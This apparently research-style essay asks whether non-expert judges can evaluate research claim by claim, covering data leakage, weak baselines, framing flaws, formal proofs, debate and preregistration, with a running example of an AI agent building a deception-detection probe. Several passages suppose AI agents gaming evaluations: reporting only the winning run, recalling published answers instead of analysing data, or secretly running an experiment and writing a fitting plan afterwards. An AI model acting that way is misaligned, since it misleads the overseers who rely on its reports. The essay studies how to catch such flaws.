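Over 50 simulations the estimated error averaged 3%. The true error is 50%.

With 50 samples, a random predictor's correlation with the labels typically differs from zero by about 1/√49, or 0.14. Among 5,000 such predictors, the best hundred will reach roughly 0.3 or more by chance. Because the analyst picked them for how well they matched all 50 samples, these chance correlations appear in the ten held-out samples as well as the 40 used for training. In the textbook's example, the chosen predictors had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels of ten samples taken at random. The correct procedure is to choose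 the predictors afresh in every round, using only that round's training samples. The correlations in the held-out samples then average about zero.

A judge of the first step would see a sensible way to cut 5,000 predictors to 100, and a judge of the third would see code that trains on 40 samples and scores on ten others. The flaw is that the first step chose the predictors using samples that the third step later treats as new.

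Published research contains the same mistake. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes analyses with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 predictors, in which cross-validation gave error rates very close to zero. The error was 15 to 20 percentage points higher on samples kept out of the whole process. In the most extreme of these datasets, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) could get an estimated error of zero even after scrambling the class labels.

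Scrambling is a good check for non-experts. Someone shuffles the labels and reruns the entire analysis, and if the score is still better than chance, there is a leak somewhere. The judge only has to look at one number and doesn't need to know what went wrong.

Shuffling the labels can miss the leak in the probe, though. If someone shuffles the labels of the 4,000 answers individually, answers to the same prompt no longer share a label, so the near-copies become useless and the score drops to 50%, just as it would without a leak. To expose the leak, they would have to shuffle by prompt, so that all ten answers to a prompt get the same random label. Only someone who already suspected that the prompts were the problem would think of doing that.

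### How common leakage is

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had looked for errors in work using machine learning. The reviews found errors in 294 papers, and all 22 reported leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan call the count a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024.

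They sort leakage into eight types, and at least five of these are interaction flaws:

- processing the training and test data together;
- choosing predictors on both together;
- duplicates that land on both sides of the split;
- testing a forecast on data from before the training period;
- training and test samples that depend on each other, such as two scans of one patient.

A single judge could in principle catch two of the other types: having no test data, and using a predictor that gives the answer away, as when a model predicts high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for it. The last type, an unrepresentative test set, has more to do with framing.

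Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies of civil-war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex models do far better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old method. Of the 12 papers they reviewed, four made this comparison, and all four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two others incorrectly reused a dataset filled in this way, and the fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as predictors. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in any meaningful way. According to the Princeton page, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers.

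Other counts vary widely. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* covers 95 papers on diagnosing schizophrenia from brain waves, and 61 of them had leakage from how they split the data, how they chose predictors, or both. The median best accuracy was 97% in papers with leakage and 86% in papers without it, though some of the gap may have other causes because the two groups contain different studies. Of the 44 Alzheimer's studies in the review mentioned above, only two met all the review's criteria for a credible score.

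By contrast, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rates 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. It relied on the studies' own descriptions of how they handled the data, and such descriptions would not have revealed any of the four errors in the civil-war papers. Two reviews of software that detects bleeding in images of the gut differ in a similar way. One found only 2.9% of studies at high risk for internal validation. The other, *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Gastrointestinal Bleeding Detection in Capsule Endoscopy*, used a stricter framework and rated only two of 15 studies as low risk for validation, although 12 of those 15 also appear in the first review. Asking whether a study used cross-validation is close to a local check, and nearly all studies pass it.

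Research on language models has a version of the problem that is hard to avoid. Developers train these models on large parts of the internet, so a model may have read the test questions before anyone tests it. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found data leakage in 57% of the papers it considered on language models in computer security. It also measured the effect of deliberately adding test data to the training data. Leaking 20% of the test data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score then rose almost linearly with further leakage.

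Most of these counts come from work that applied machine learning to medicine, politics or security, and reviewers may prefer to look where they expect errors. We can therefore infer little from the counts about how often AI agents make such mistakes, but they are decent evidence that careful people regularly produce interaction flaws and that journals publish them.

### Weak baselines and overused tests

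A comparison between two methods can also be unfair even when both scores are correct. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Some of the papers reported surprising results, such as better reasoning after training on a single example or with random rewards. In most of the seven, they found that the score reported for the starting model was far below the one its developer had published or the one it got on standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model did when properly tested.

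The version posted on the forum LessWrong adds that changes to the test could have produced the same gains without any training, such as asking for answers in the correct format, reading the answers more reliably, and using the recommended settings for randomness. Suppose a starting model can solve 60% of a set of problems but writes a quarter of its correct answers in a form that the scoring program can't read, so it scores 45%. Training teaches it the right form, and it now scores 58%. The logs support both scores, and the reported gain is 13 points, even though the model has become slightly worse at mathematics.

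*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links the conflicting conclusions in this area to how well a model suits the task. That would also be an interaction, since the model and the task could both be sound choices individually.

Unequal tuning has a similar effect. Suppose two methods are equally good, and changing the settings makes either one's score vary with a standard deviation of two points. If a researcher tries fifty settings for the new method and three for the baseline and reports the best of each, the new method will come out ahead by 2.8 points on average. (The best of fifty random draws lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three about 0.85.)

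Repeatedly using one test set to choose between models is like tuning on it. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* calls this multi-test leakage and recommends making such choices on separate validation data. Suppose an agent tries 100 variants of a probe, each of which would get 90% of new answers right. On 800 test answers, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the variants' errors are independent, the best score will average about 92.7%, or about 93.4% with 1,000 variants. The inflation is smaller if the variants mostly fail on the same answers. It can be much larger on a small test, and some popular mathematics tests for language models have only 30 to 40 questions. If ten variants each have a 50% chance of getting each of 30 questions right, the best score will average about 64%.

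A judge who examined any one of those 100 runs would find that it correctly trained on the training data and scored on the test data. To see the problem, the judge must know that there were 100 runs and that the winning run was chosen by its test score. If the agent reports only the winning run, that information is missing from the tree, and the flaw is an omission.

A whole field can overfit to a dataset even if each paper tests its method only once, because the method builds on earlier ones that researchers kept for doing well on the same data. *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, a researcher's list of ways to exaggerate a system's performance, includes the continued use of old datasets, and its author admits to having done it.

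*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared the effects of four classes of leakage on 2,047 datasets. Leakage through selection had the largest effect, ahead of memorisation, which can help people decide what to check first.

### Turning the relation into a claim

Supporters of factored evaluation have a good reply to all this. Once somebody has described an interaction flaw, they can add a claim that rules it out, and one judge can check that claim like any other. This is an interface claim, which states what one step must guarantee for another. For the flaws described so far, the claims might be:

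| Flaw | Interface claim | What the judge compares |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases on both sides of the split | No prompt has answers in both parts | Two lists of prompt numbers |
| Predictors chosen too early | The selection script read no held-out sample | The script's input file and the list of held-out samples |
| Weak baseline | The starting model's score matches its developer's published score | Two numbers |
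| Overused test data | The agent opened the test data only after it had fixed its choices | Two dates in an access log |
| Seconds read as milliseconds | Both scripts use the same unit | Two lines of code |

None of these claims is harder to check than the ones already in the tree, and several are easier. A reader can check the claim about prompts in a few seconds with a spreadsheet.

A computer can check some relations without a judge. If half of the test answers are deceptive, accuracy is the average of the share of deceptive answers the probe catches and the share of honest answers it clears. A report that gives these shares as 90% and 94% and the accuracy as 96% must contain a mistake, because the average is 92%. Fazekas and Kovács used such consistency checks on medical image processing. According to *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026), they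 found inconsistencies in about 30% of 100 highly cited papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan's "model info sheet" amounts to a ready-made set of interface claims. In answering its 21 questions, researchers must argue, one type of leakage at a time, that their model is free of it. Kapoor and Narayanan say the sheets would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers. But a researcher can fill in a sheet falsely, and a reviewer can verify the answers only if the reviewer has the code and data to rerun the analysis.

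Engineers have worked on the general problem for decades. When they want to prove that a processor or a large program behaves correctly, they often can't examine every state that the whole system could be in, so they verify it one component at a time. The difficulty, as *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning* explains, is that a component often works only if the rest of the system sends it suitable inputs. The engineers therefore write down what each component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. In its simplest form, assume-guarantee reasoning follows this rule:

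If A guarantees g, and B guarantees p whenever g holds, then A and B together guarantee p.

In the probe example, A is the splitting script, g is "no prompt has answers in both parts", B is the scoring script, and p is "the score estimates accuracy on new prompts". B would also need other assumptions, such as that new prompts resemble the old ones. The random split doesn't guarantee g, so the proof fails at that step. The method forces somebody to ask what must be true for the score to be meaningful.

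The rule needs more care when two components depend on each other. Suppose that, according to their notes, a cleaning script outputs no duplicates if the loading script has removed them, and the loading script outputs none if the cleaning script has removed them. Both statements are true and two judges pass them, but neither script removes any duplicates. Engineers have rules that make many circular arguments safe, for example by letting each component rely only on what the other has already done.

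A rule is sound if it never proves anything false, and complete if it can prove everything true. Maier shows in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that rules of the kind he studies can't be both. But *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) presents a circular rule that is both, so the two papers presumably allow different kinds of rules. A reviewer of research can accept an incomplete rule, because incompleteness causes only false alarms.

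Engineers' practical experience is more discouraging. *You assume, we guarantee* reports that the method was not an instant solution and that success depended critically on finding suitable simplified descriptions of the components. Engineers had to go back and forth between these descriptions and the components several times, even though they had a precise specification to prove, which a research project almost never has.

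### Knowing which relations to write down

A report with 50 steps has 1,225 pairs of steps and 19,600 triples. If a judge needs ten minutes for each, the pairs take about 200 hours and the triples more than 3,000. Judges who wrongly object to 1% of pairs would also raise about 12 objections to a sound report. An AI judge could check the pairs quickly, so the number of combinations alone doesn't rule out checking them, at least if most flaws that arise between steps involve only two or three steps.

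There is some evidence on this from software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, asked how many conditions have to coincide before a program fails. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives the example of a device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute, which makes two conditions. The data from several kinds of software looked like this:

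- Of 342 recalls of medical devices, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of these faults. Only three needed more than two conditions, and the worst needed four.
- In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six.
- In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, tests of all pairs found over 80% of two classes of bug in the planner itself, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

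Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that testing pairs of variables can expose 50 to 97% of faults, depending on the study. *Our Research Program*, from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, says that nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved six variables or fewer.

If research is similar, most interaction flaws will have a small k. The paraphrase leak and the early choice of predictors both fit, since each has a k of 2. But the comparison is loose, because Kuhn and colleagues counted program settings, not steps in an argument. Their data also include only failures that somebody noticed and traced, whereas leakage usually produces no error message. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) notes that leakage tends to show up as unusually high accuracy, which few researchers are inclined to investigate.

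Testers also don't need to know in advance which combinations are dangerous because, as NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* points out, the program fails when they try one. A device with 20 settings of ten values each has 10²⁰ possible combinations, but a single test run tries 190 pairs of values, and one tool covers every pair in 180 runs. A judge who reads two steps side by side sees no such failure. Someone without training in statistics could look at the data file and the splitting code together for an hour and see nothing wrong, because they don't know that near-copies matter.

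The coupling effect hypothesis in software testing holds that tests which catch all the simple faults in a program will also catch most of the complex ones. This does not show that small checks would catch interaction flaws, because the hypothesis is about several faults occurring together, and in an interaction flaw none of the parts is faulty. *The Theory of Composite Faults* accepts that simple faults which interact strongly can produce a different kind of fault, which testers should treat as new.

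The main difficulty is knowing which interface claims to write. For familiar flaws, experts could write a standard list that covers known problems with leakage, baselines and test-set use. The list would probably catch many errors, since the same mistakes have turned up in 30 fields.

Even claims about familiar flaws have to be adapted to the case. A standard list might include "no answer appears in both parts", which is true of the probe data only because paraphrases aren't exact copies. "No prompt has answers in both parts" is the right claim only if the prompts are independent. If the agent generated the 400 prompts from 40 templates, splitting by prompt still leaks information between the parts, and the claim should be about templates. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a hard problem in general because researchers often don't know how their samples depend on each other. Similarly, "the agent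 scored both models with the same program" doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since it would have been true even though the program couldn't read the starting model's answers.

Experts also revise their views on what is safe. The textbook that warns against choosing predictors too early allows screening that ignores the class labels, such as keeping the predictors that vary most. But it now seems that even rescaling all the data before cross-validation can bias the estimate in either direction, a problem that a list written from the textbook would have left out.

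An AI judge very likely knows more about leakage than a layperson, so it seems well worth asking one to propose interface claims for every pair of steps. But if the agent missed the paraphrases, a judge built on the same model may miss them too.

Testing on fresh data avoids much of this difficulty. After the agent has frozen its probe, someone who has never seen the 400 prompts writes 100 new ones, and a judge compares the probe's score on them with the reported 96%. A large drop exposes leakage from paraphrases, templates, early selection or overused test data, and the judge doesn't need to know which of these caused it. Machine-learning competitions work roughly like this, with an outside party keeping the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan note that most scientists, by contrast, have the whole dataset while they build their models. A laboratory could withhold some data from its agents. Fresh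 data would still not reveal an unfair baseline, and whoever writes the new prompts has to decide what kinds of deception to cover.

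## True claims that answer the wrong question or leave something out

Suppose the agent in the probe example fixes the leak by splitting the data by prompt, and someone outside the project writes 100 new prompts as a further test. The probe still scores 96%, but the result may be worthless because of where the agent got its examples of deception.

The agent needed answers that it could label with confidence, so it told the language model to lie. It added an instruction such as "Give a false answer and make it convincing" to 200 of the 400 prompts, and labelled the answers to those prompts "deceptive". The other 200 prompts had no such instruction, and the agent labelled their answers "honest". The model did as it was told, so the data look like this:

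| | False answers | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Told to lie | 2,000, labelled "deceptive" | none |
| Not told to lie | none | 2,000, labelled "honest" |

A model's internal activity while it writes an answer also reflects the prompt, so the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction. On these data, perfect detectors of the instruction and of deceit would agree on every answer, so their scores would be identical. The new prompts don't help if they use the same instruction. A safety team wants to catch a model that lies without being told to, which is the empty cell at the bottom left, but a detector of the instruction would label all of those answers honest.

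All six of the agent's claims are true. The instruction appears only in the script that generated the answers, and no claim cites that script as evidence. The judges of the six steps have no reason to open it, and the judge of the top step is not shown any evidence.

The report misleads without a single false claim, so this is a framing flaw. Such flaws come in four main kinds, and the probe report could contain all of them:

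- **The measure does not capture the concept.** The agent measured how well the probe recognises lies told on request, and called this detecting deception.
- **The report omits relevant evidence.** Perhaps the agent also tried the probe on three other language models, and it failed on all of them.
- **The comparison flatters the result.** The baseline read only the wording of the answers. A one-line program that searched the prompts for "Give a false answer" would have scored 100%.
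- **The conclusion is wider than the evidence.** "Detects deceptive answers" covers models, subjects and kinds of lie that the agent never tried.

Omissions violate the assumption that the claims cover everything that could undermine the result. The other kinds of problem mostly violate the assumption that the root claim answers the question that matters. A single decision, such as telling the model to lie, can cause several of these problems at once.

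### Measures that miss the concept

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the concept it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe intelligence or a personality trait directly. Language model benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, have the same difficulty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In one popular benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. Anyone can check that a model got 900 of 1,000 answers right, but it is much harder to tell whether the model reasons well, since it may have memorised similar problems.

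Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced such benchmarks. Almost all the papers had a weakness in at least one of the four areas. About 78% defined their phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The scores in these papers may well be accurate, and a reviewer who only checked them against the logs would have no reason to object.

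Some problems in the review resemble the one in the probe data. About 21% of the benchmarks require a particular output format that can itself be hard for models to produce, so a reasoning score partly measures how well a model follows instructions. Benchmarks that reuse questions from a no-calculator exam contain numbers that the examiners chose to keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on those questions does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers, which language models handle less well.

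Experts don't always agree on these matters. Two reviewers independently assessed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers had the whole paper and a shared list of questions, much more than a judge making a local check would have.

Two tests from psychology can replace part of this judgment with numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that measures of the same thing should agree with each other (convergent validity), and that the pattern of agreement should separate them from measures of other things (discriminant validity). To test the probe for convergent validity, someone could try it on lies with a different origin, for instance in a game where the model gains by bluffing. To test discriminant validity, they could instruct the model to lie and then tell it to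 ignore that instruction. If the model answers truthfully and the probe still labels 90% of those answers "deceptive", it is probably reacting to the instruction. A non-expert can read that percentage, but someone must first suspect that the instruction affects the probe.

### True statements in a misleading order

A writer can also mislead people by rearranging events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy goes out with John. If a writer puts the outing first, readers will infer that it provoked the violence, although every event did happen.

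Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 cases built from summaries of television episodes and books. A language model listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new account in which each event followed the one before. The researchers controlled the difficulty through the share of pairs of events in the wrong order:

shuffle = reversed pairs ÷ (n(n − 1) / 2)

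where n is the number of events. An account with ten events has 45 pairs. The easiest lies reversed 80 to 90% of the pairs, or 36 to 40 of the 45, and the hardest reversed 5 to 15%, or three to six. Human annotators examined 200 of the lies and found that almost all of them kept the events intact but changed the meaning.

Zheng and colleagues then asked how often a checker would score a true summary above a lie. Guessing gives 50%. The three checkers below all used the same language model, GPT-4o-mini:

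| Checker | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each fact separately (FactScore) | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| Reads the whole account | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| Checks each fact, then the order of events (DoveScore) | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

The first row is expected, because a checker that takes the facts one at a time loses their order. But the model did not do well when given the whole account either. That model dates from 2024, and current models would probably do much better.

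The third row is the most relevant to factored evaluation. DoveScore still splits the text, but it multiplies the share of events that are true by the share of event pairs in the right order, and it matched reading the whole text. MontageLie is therefore good evidence that the usual way of splitting a text loses information, but weaker evidence that no way of splitting it would work. Zheng and colleagues knew to check the order because they had shuffled the events themselves. Their check would not catch an account that left out the violence but kept the other events in order.

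True claims can mislead when a report leaves out the order of events. "The agent predicted that the probe would work best on the model's middle layers" and "the probe worked best on the middle layers" can both be true even if the agent wrote the prediction after seeing the result. A reader who assumes the prediction came first will think the result is much stronger evidence than it is.

### Failed runs and unreported analyses

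Ought's film judges often overlooked missing evidence. In AI research, the missing evidence may be a failed run. Suppose an agent tests 20 changes to a training method, none of which has any effect, at the 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one change appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A report on that change alone can be accurate in every detail while leaving out the other tests.

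Companies sometimes disclose that they selected their results. OpenAI states in *First Proof submissions*, its answers to a set of research-level mathematics problems, that people chose some of the answers as the best of a few attempts. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI also published ten mathematical results that had each cost less than $2,000. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, remarked that there was no news on how many other problems the company had spent that much on without finding a solution. If OpenAI had tried 100 problems at that price to get these ten results, the average cost per solution would have been up to $20,000.

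Failed attempts don't make a proof invalid, so they matter only to someone who wants to know what the model can do or how much it costs. But failed attempts at an experiment affect how far the result can be trusted, because one success in 20 tries is roughly what chance would produce.

An analyst can also leave out alternative analyses without having tried them. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts a well-known study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The teams had made different reasonable choices, such as which other variables to adjust for. A reader of only one team's report would not have known that the answer depended on that team's choices.

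Bertran and colleagues repeated this kind of study with AI agents, on the football data and two other datasets. They specified in advance the exact quantity each agent had to estimate, and had an AI auditor check the full record of each run for invalid methods and invented results. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The results of the runs that passed still differed, on one dataset even in the direction of the effect.

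The agents' instructions also made a large difference. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for supporting results. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs from agents under the strongest encouragement, compared with 23% under neutral instructions. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. The auditor could see everything an agent had done in a run, far more than a judge who sees one step, but it could not tell from that run how the others had come out. If 30% of valid analyses support a hypothesis, someone who runs ten independent ones has a 97% chance of getting at least one supporting result to show a reviewer.

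In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. Agents that counted dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. These findings can both be right, because the dollar value of trading can grow while fewer shares are traded if the share price rises. This one choice explained 95% of the variation in the agents' answers. The claim that "volume grew by 6.1% a year" would pass a check against the data, but a reader might never learn that the number of shares traded fell.

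Gao and Xiao then examined ten published papers from a leading management journal. One agent listed the choices each paper's researchers could have made, and another rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone had seen a result. A third ran the main combinations of acceptable options, 1,755 analyses in all. An analysis supported a paper's conclusion if its effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as the paper's.

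The agents reproduced the main estimate of all ten papers, so a judge who compared the published numbers with a rerun would have passed every one. But the share of acceptable analyses that supported the main conclusion ranged from 78% in one paper to 0% in two others. The published texts mostly omitted the choices that mattered most. In one paper, 58% of the analyses supported the conclusion under the researchers' definition of the outcome, and 2% did under an alternative definition.

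One of the two papers with no support studied a change that reached different groups at different times. A common method for such data compares groups that have just changed with others, including some that changed earlier and may already show the effect. When the agents excluded those earlier groups, most analyses pointed in the opposite direction. The researchers may have used a standard method in good faith, so a comparison can make a result look better supported than it is without anyone intending it.

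These percentages do not measure how many of the papers are wrong. Gao and Xiao did not choose all ten papers at random, an AI agent decided which alternative analyses were acceptable, and each of those counted equally, whether most specialists would prefer it or barely tolerate it. Five of the papers also contain an explicit claim that the result is robust, which their own data do not support. These are false claims rather than framing flaws, and a judge with the data and a suitable program could catch them.

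### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics comes closest to the goal of factored evaluation. A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Most of the recent AI work in mathematics uses one called Lean. It checks every step, and it also checks that the steps fit together. A proof that Lean accepts therefore satisfies the first three premises almost perfectly. But the proof establishes only the statement in the file, and somebody still has to decide whether that statement means what people think it means.

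Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, found a case where the difference would have reversed the answer. The mathematician Paul Erdős had offered $1,000 for settling a conjecture about two kinds of sets of whole numbers:

- In a Sidon set, no difference between two members occurs twice. The set {1, 2, 3} fails because 2 − 1 = 3 − 2.
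- In a perfect difference set modulo v, the differences between members leave every remainder from 1 to v − 1 exactly once on division by v. For example, the differences in {1, 2, 4} are 1, 2, 3, −1, −2 and −3. Modulo 7, the last three become 6, 5 and 4, so each remainder from 1 to 6 appears once.

Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set is contained in a finite perfect difference set. Alexeev and Mixon disproved this by showing that no such set contains {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}. They had ChatGPT write a formal proof of more than 6,000 lines, which Lean checks in under half a minute.

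A public collection called Formal Conjectures already had the conjecture in Lean. One version placed no restriction on v, so it accidentally allowed v = 0. Working modulo 0 means working with the ordinary integers, where every finite Sidon set does extend to a perfect difference set, which is infinite. The formal statement was therefore true although the conjecture is false. Someone could have proved it, had Lean confirm every step, and announced that Erdős was right. Alexeev and Mixon added the condition v ≠ 0 and read the final statement carefully. They also proved a few simple known facts about their definitions, because these proofs would probably have failed if the definitions had been wrong.

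Such mistakes are common even in careful work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand. People experienced in both the mathematics and Lean reviewed each translation. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another seven cases, the translation was faithful but the published theorem was false because it omitted a condition, usually a trivial one. Browning and colleagues also report that by October 2026 the maintainers of Formal Conjectures, a collection of about 3,600 statements, had merged 511 corrections to statements.

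These translators had an exact text to work from. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the project's own paper, analyzes 291 corrected statements and attributes at least 83% of them to errors in translation, meaning the original wording was accurate and explicit. Sometimes the original wording is itself unclear. In January 2026, an AI system called Aristotle produced a formal proof for another Erdős problem, number 728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the wording on the website that lists these problems was vague, and nobody could be sure that the proof settled the version Erdős had intended. Checking the proof could not resolve that doubt. Participants in the site's forum worked out which version he had meant, and Aristotle then proved it too.

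Still, proof assistants leave the reviewer much less to check. Alexeev and Mixon had to read a few definitions and one statement carefully instead of 6,000 lines. A machine-learning result can't be reduced in this way, because a claim like "the probe detects deceptive answers" has no agreed formal definition, and the probe's behaviour in use depends on facts about the world that no proof covers.

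### Asking whether the claims support the conclusion

In Barnes and Christiano's debates between people, a dishonest debater could make only correct claims that together suggested something false. The rules required the honest debater to dispute one claim, but none of the claims was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round that asks which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater can dispute this question and explain why the implication is misleading.

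This gives the objection a place in the procedure, since a critic who may dispute only listed claims cannot raise a framing flaw. But the question is of limited use to a judge without a critic. The judge of the top step in a claim tree already answers a very similar question, and Ought's judges often missed gaps that were in plain view. In the probe example, the gap is hidden, because the judge sees only six claims about answers, splits and scores, none of which mentions an instruction to lie.

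Barnes and Christiano also let debaters ask a "question-definer" what a problem meant, because their physics problems were sometimes ambiguous. This person did not see the debate and did not need to know more physics than the judge. Similarly, before a research agent starts, a member of the safety team could answer questions such as "Does a lie that somebody asked for count as deception?" Answering this takes no expertise in machine learning, and the answer would have ruled out the agent's data. But someone has to think of the question, and an agent that detects nothing odd about its data will not ask it.

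### An opponent who supplies what is missing

An opponent can do much more. Suppose a second AI agent has access to all the project's files and is rewarded for finding faults. It reports that every deceptive answer came with an instruction to lie, and points to the line in the generating script that adds the instruction. Any judge can confirm that the line is there. To show why it matters, the opponent proposes the test in which the model receives the instruction and a request to ignore it, and predicts that the probe will classify the truthful answers as deceptive. The judge then compares the prediction with the outcome, and doesn't need to understand probes for either check.

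In Browning and colleagues' audit, AI models found mistakes that expert reviewers had missed, which is encouraging. But the models could compare the translations with the original papers, while an opponent in the probe example has no text that settles what "deception" means. Models also seem worse at spotting errors in their own statements. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project to formalise part of the theory of machine learning, in which three false target statements survived several rounds of checking by the AI. The agent kept failing to prove them and suggested larger and larger changes to the proof, until a person constructed counterexamples.

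An opponent may also share the agent's blind spots. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated change by fitting a trend line. In an earlier study, 58% of human teams used a different approach, which none of the agents tried, though the wording of the task may have encouraged trend lines. When the agents reviewed each other's work, many revised their analyses, but the spread of answers hardly changed. After the agents then saw the five best-rated reports, 87% of those that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. An opponent so easily swayed by other reports would be little help to a judge who wants to know which measure suits the question.

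Even a capable opponent cannot cite a failed run that nobody recorded. The laboratory has to keep the records, for example by having its computing cluster log every job. A judge can then compare the number of runs in the log with the number in the report.

The judge must also handle dishonest or trivial objections. Every report leaves out nearly everything that happened, so an opponent can always name an omission. In the best-supported result among Gao and Xiao's ten papers, 75 of 96 analyses agreed with the conclusion. A hostile opponent could pick one of the other 21, and a judge who sees only that one may reject a fairly robust result. A better approach would be to show the judge the share of all acceptable analyses that agree. That number is easy to read, and Gao and Xiao produced their analyses for a median of $56 per paper. But deciding which analyses are acceptable still takes expertise.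 Their agents listed 1,857 options and rated 624 of them "questionable", so a good deal depended on judgment.

A fixed list of choices can also leave out one that matters. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that when Bertran and colleagues catalogued their agents' choices, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit the categories, and that one uncatalogued decision changed a conclusion.

### Fixing the choices in advance

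Preregistration means that, before seeing any results, researchers record what they will measure, which comparison they will make and what they will count as success. It suits non-expert judges because they mostly have to match the plan against the records of what was done. One judge can check that the baseline in the report is the planned one, another that the number of seeds in the log matches the plan, and another that the plan is dated before the first run. Preregistration is also easier to enforce with AI agents, since a laboratory can withhold the test data until the agent submits its plan.

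A plan helps most against unreported runs, flattering comparisons and predictions written after the fact, but how much it helps depends on how detailed it is. Bertran and colleagues fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and their agents still reached conflicting conclusions. When they gave the agents one human team's documented method for the football data, the estimates clustered around that team's result, and the choices the team had left undocumented did not change the conclusion. A plan that detailed would leave an agent much less room to choose a favourable analysis.

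An AI agent can undermine a plan in ways that are harder for a person. It may have read the published results during training and so know the answer before writing its prediction. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents recalled the football findings instead of analysing the data. An agent with spare computing time could also run the whole experiment, delete the output and then write a plan that fits. A judge who sees only the plan and the report cannot detect either problem.

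Mathematicians have something close to preregistration in Formal Conjectures, a collection of formal statements of open problems. People write and review each statement before anyone has a proof, so nobody can later adjust it to fit their argument. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, others confirmed it with a formal proof that used the statement already in the collection. The maintainers also have AI systems try to prove and disprove the statements, because a surprisingly easy proof often means the statement was written incorrectly. A laboratory could test a planned experiment in a similar way by asking for the simplest trick that would score well, which for the probe is the one-line program that searches for the instruction.

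Without such a test, preregistration would not fix the labels in the probe example. The agent could preregister a plan to tell the model to lie on 200 prompts, train a probe on the answers and count 90% accuracy as success. If it then followed the plan exactly, every judge would correctly report that it had.

### Flaws that can be split once someone sees them

People can split most of the framing flaws described here into small checks, but only after someone has noticed the flaw. When the order of events matters, a checker can compare pairs of events. When v can be 0, a person who knows no mathematics can check that the file contains "v ≠ 0". The instruction in the probe data becomes a line in a script and a test with a numerical outcome. These checks are as small as the interface claims that expose interaction flaws. Critics of factored evaluation sometimes treat framing flaws as proof that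 people cannot split up the checking of research, but most of these examples do not support so strong a conclusion.

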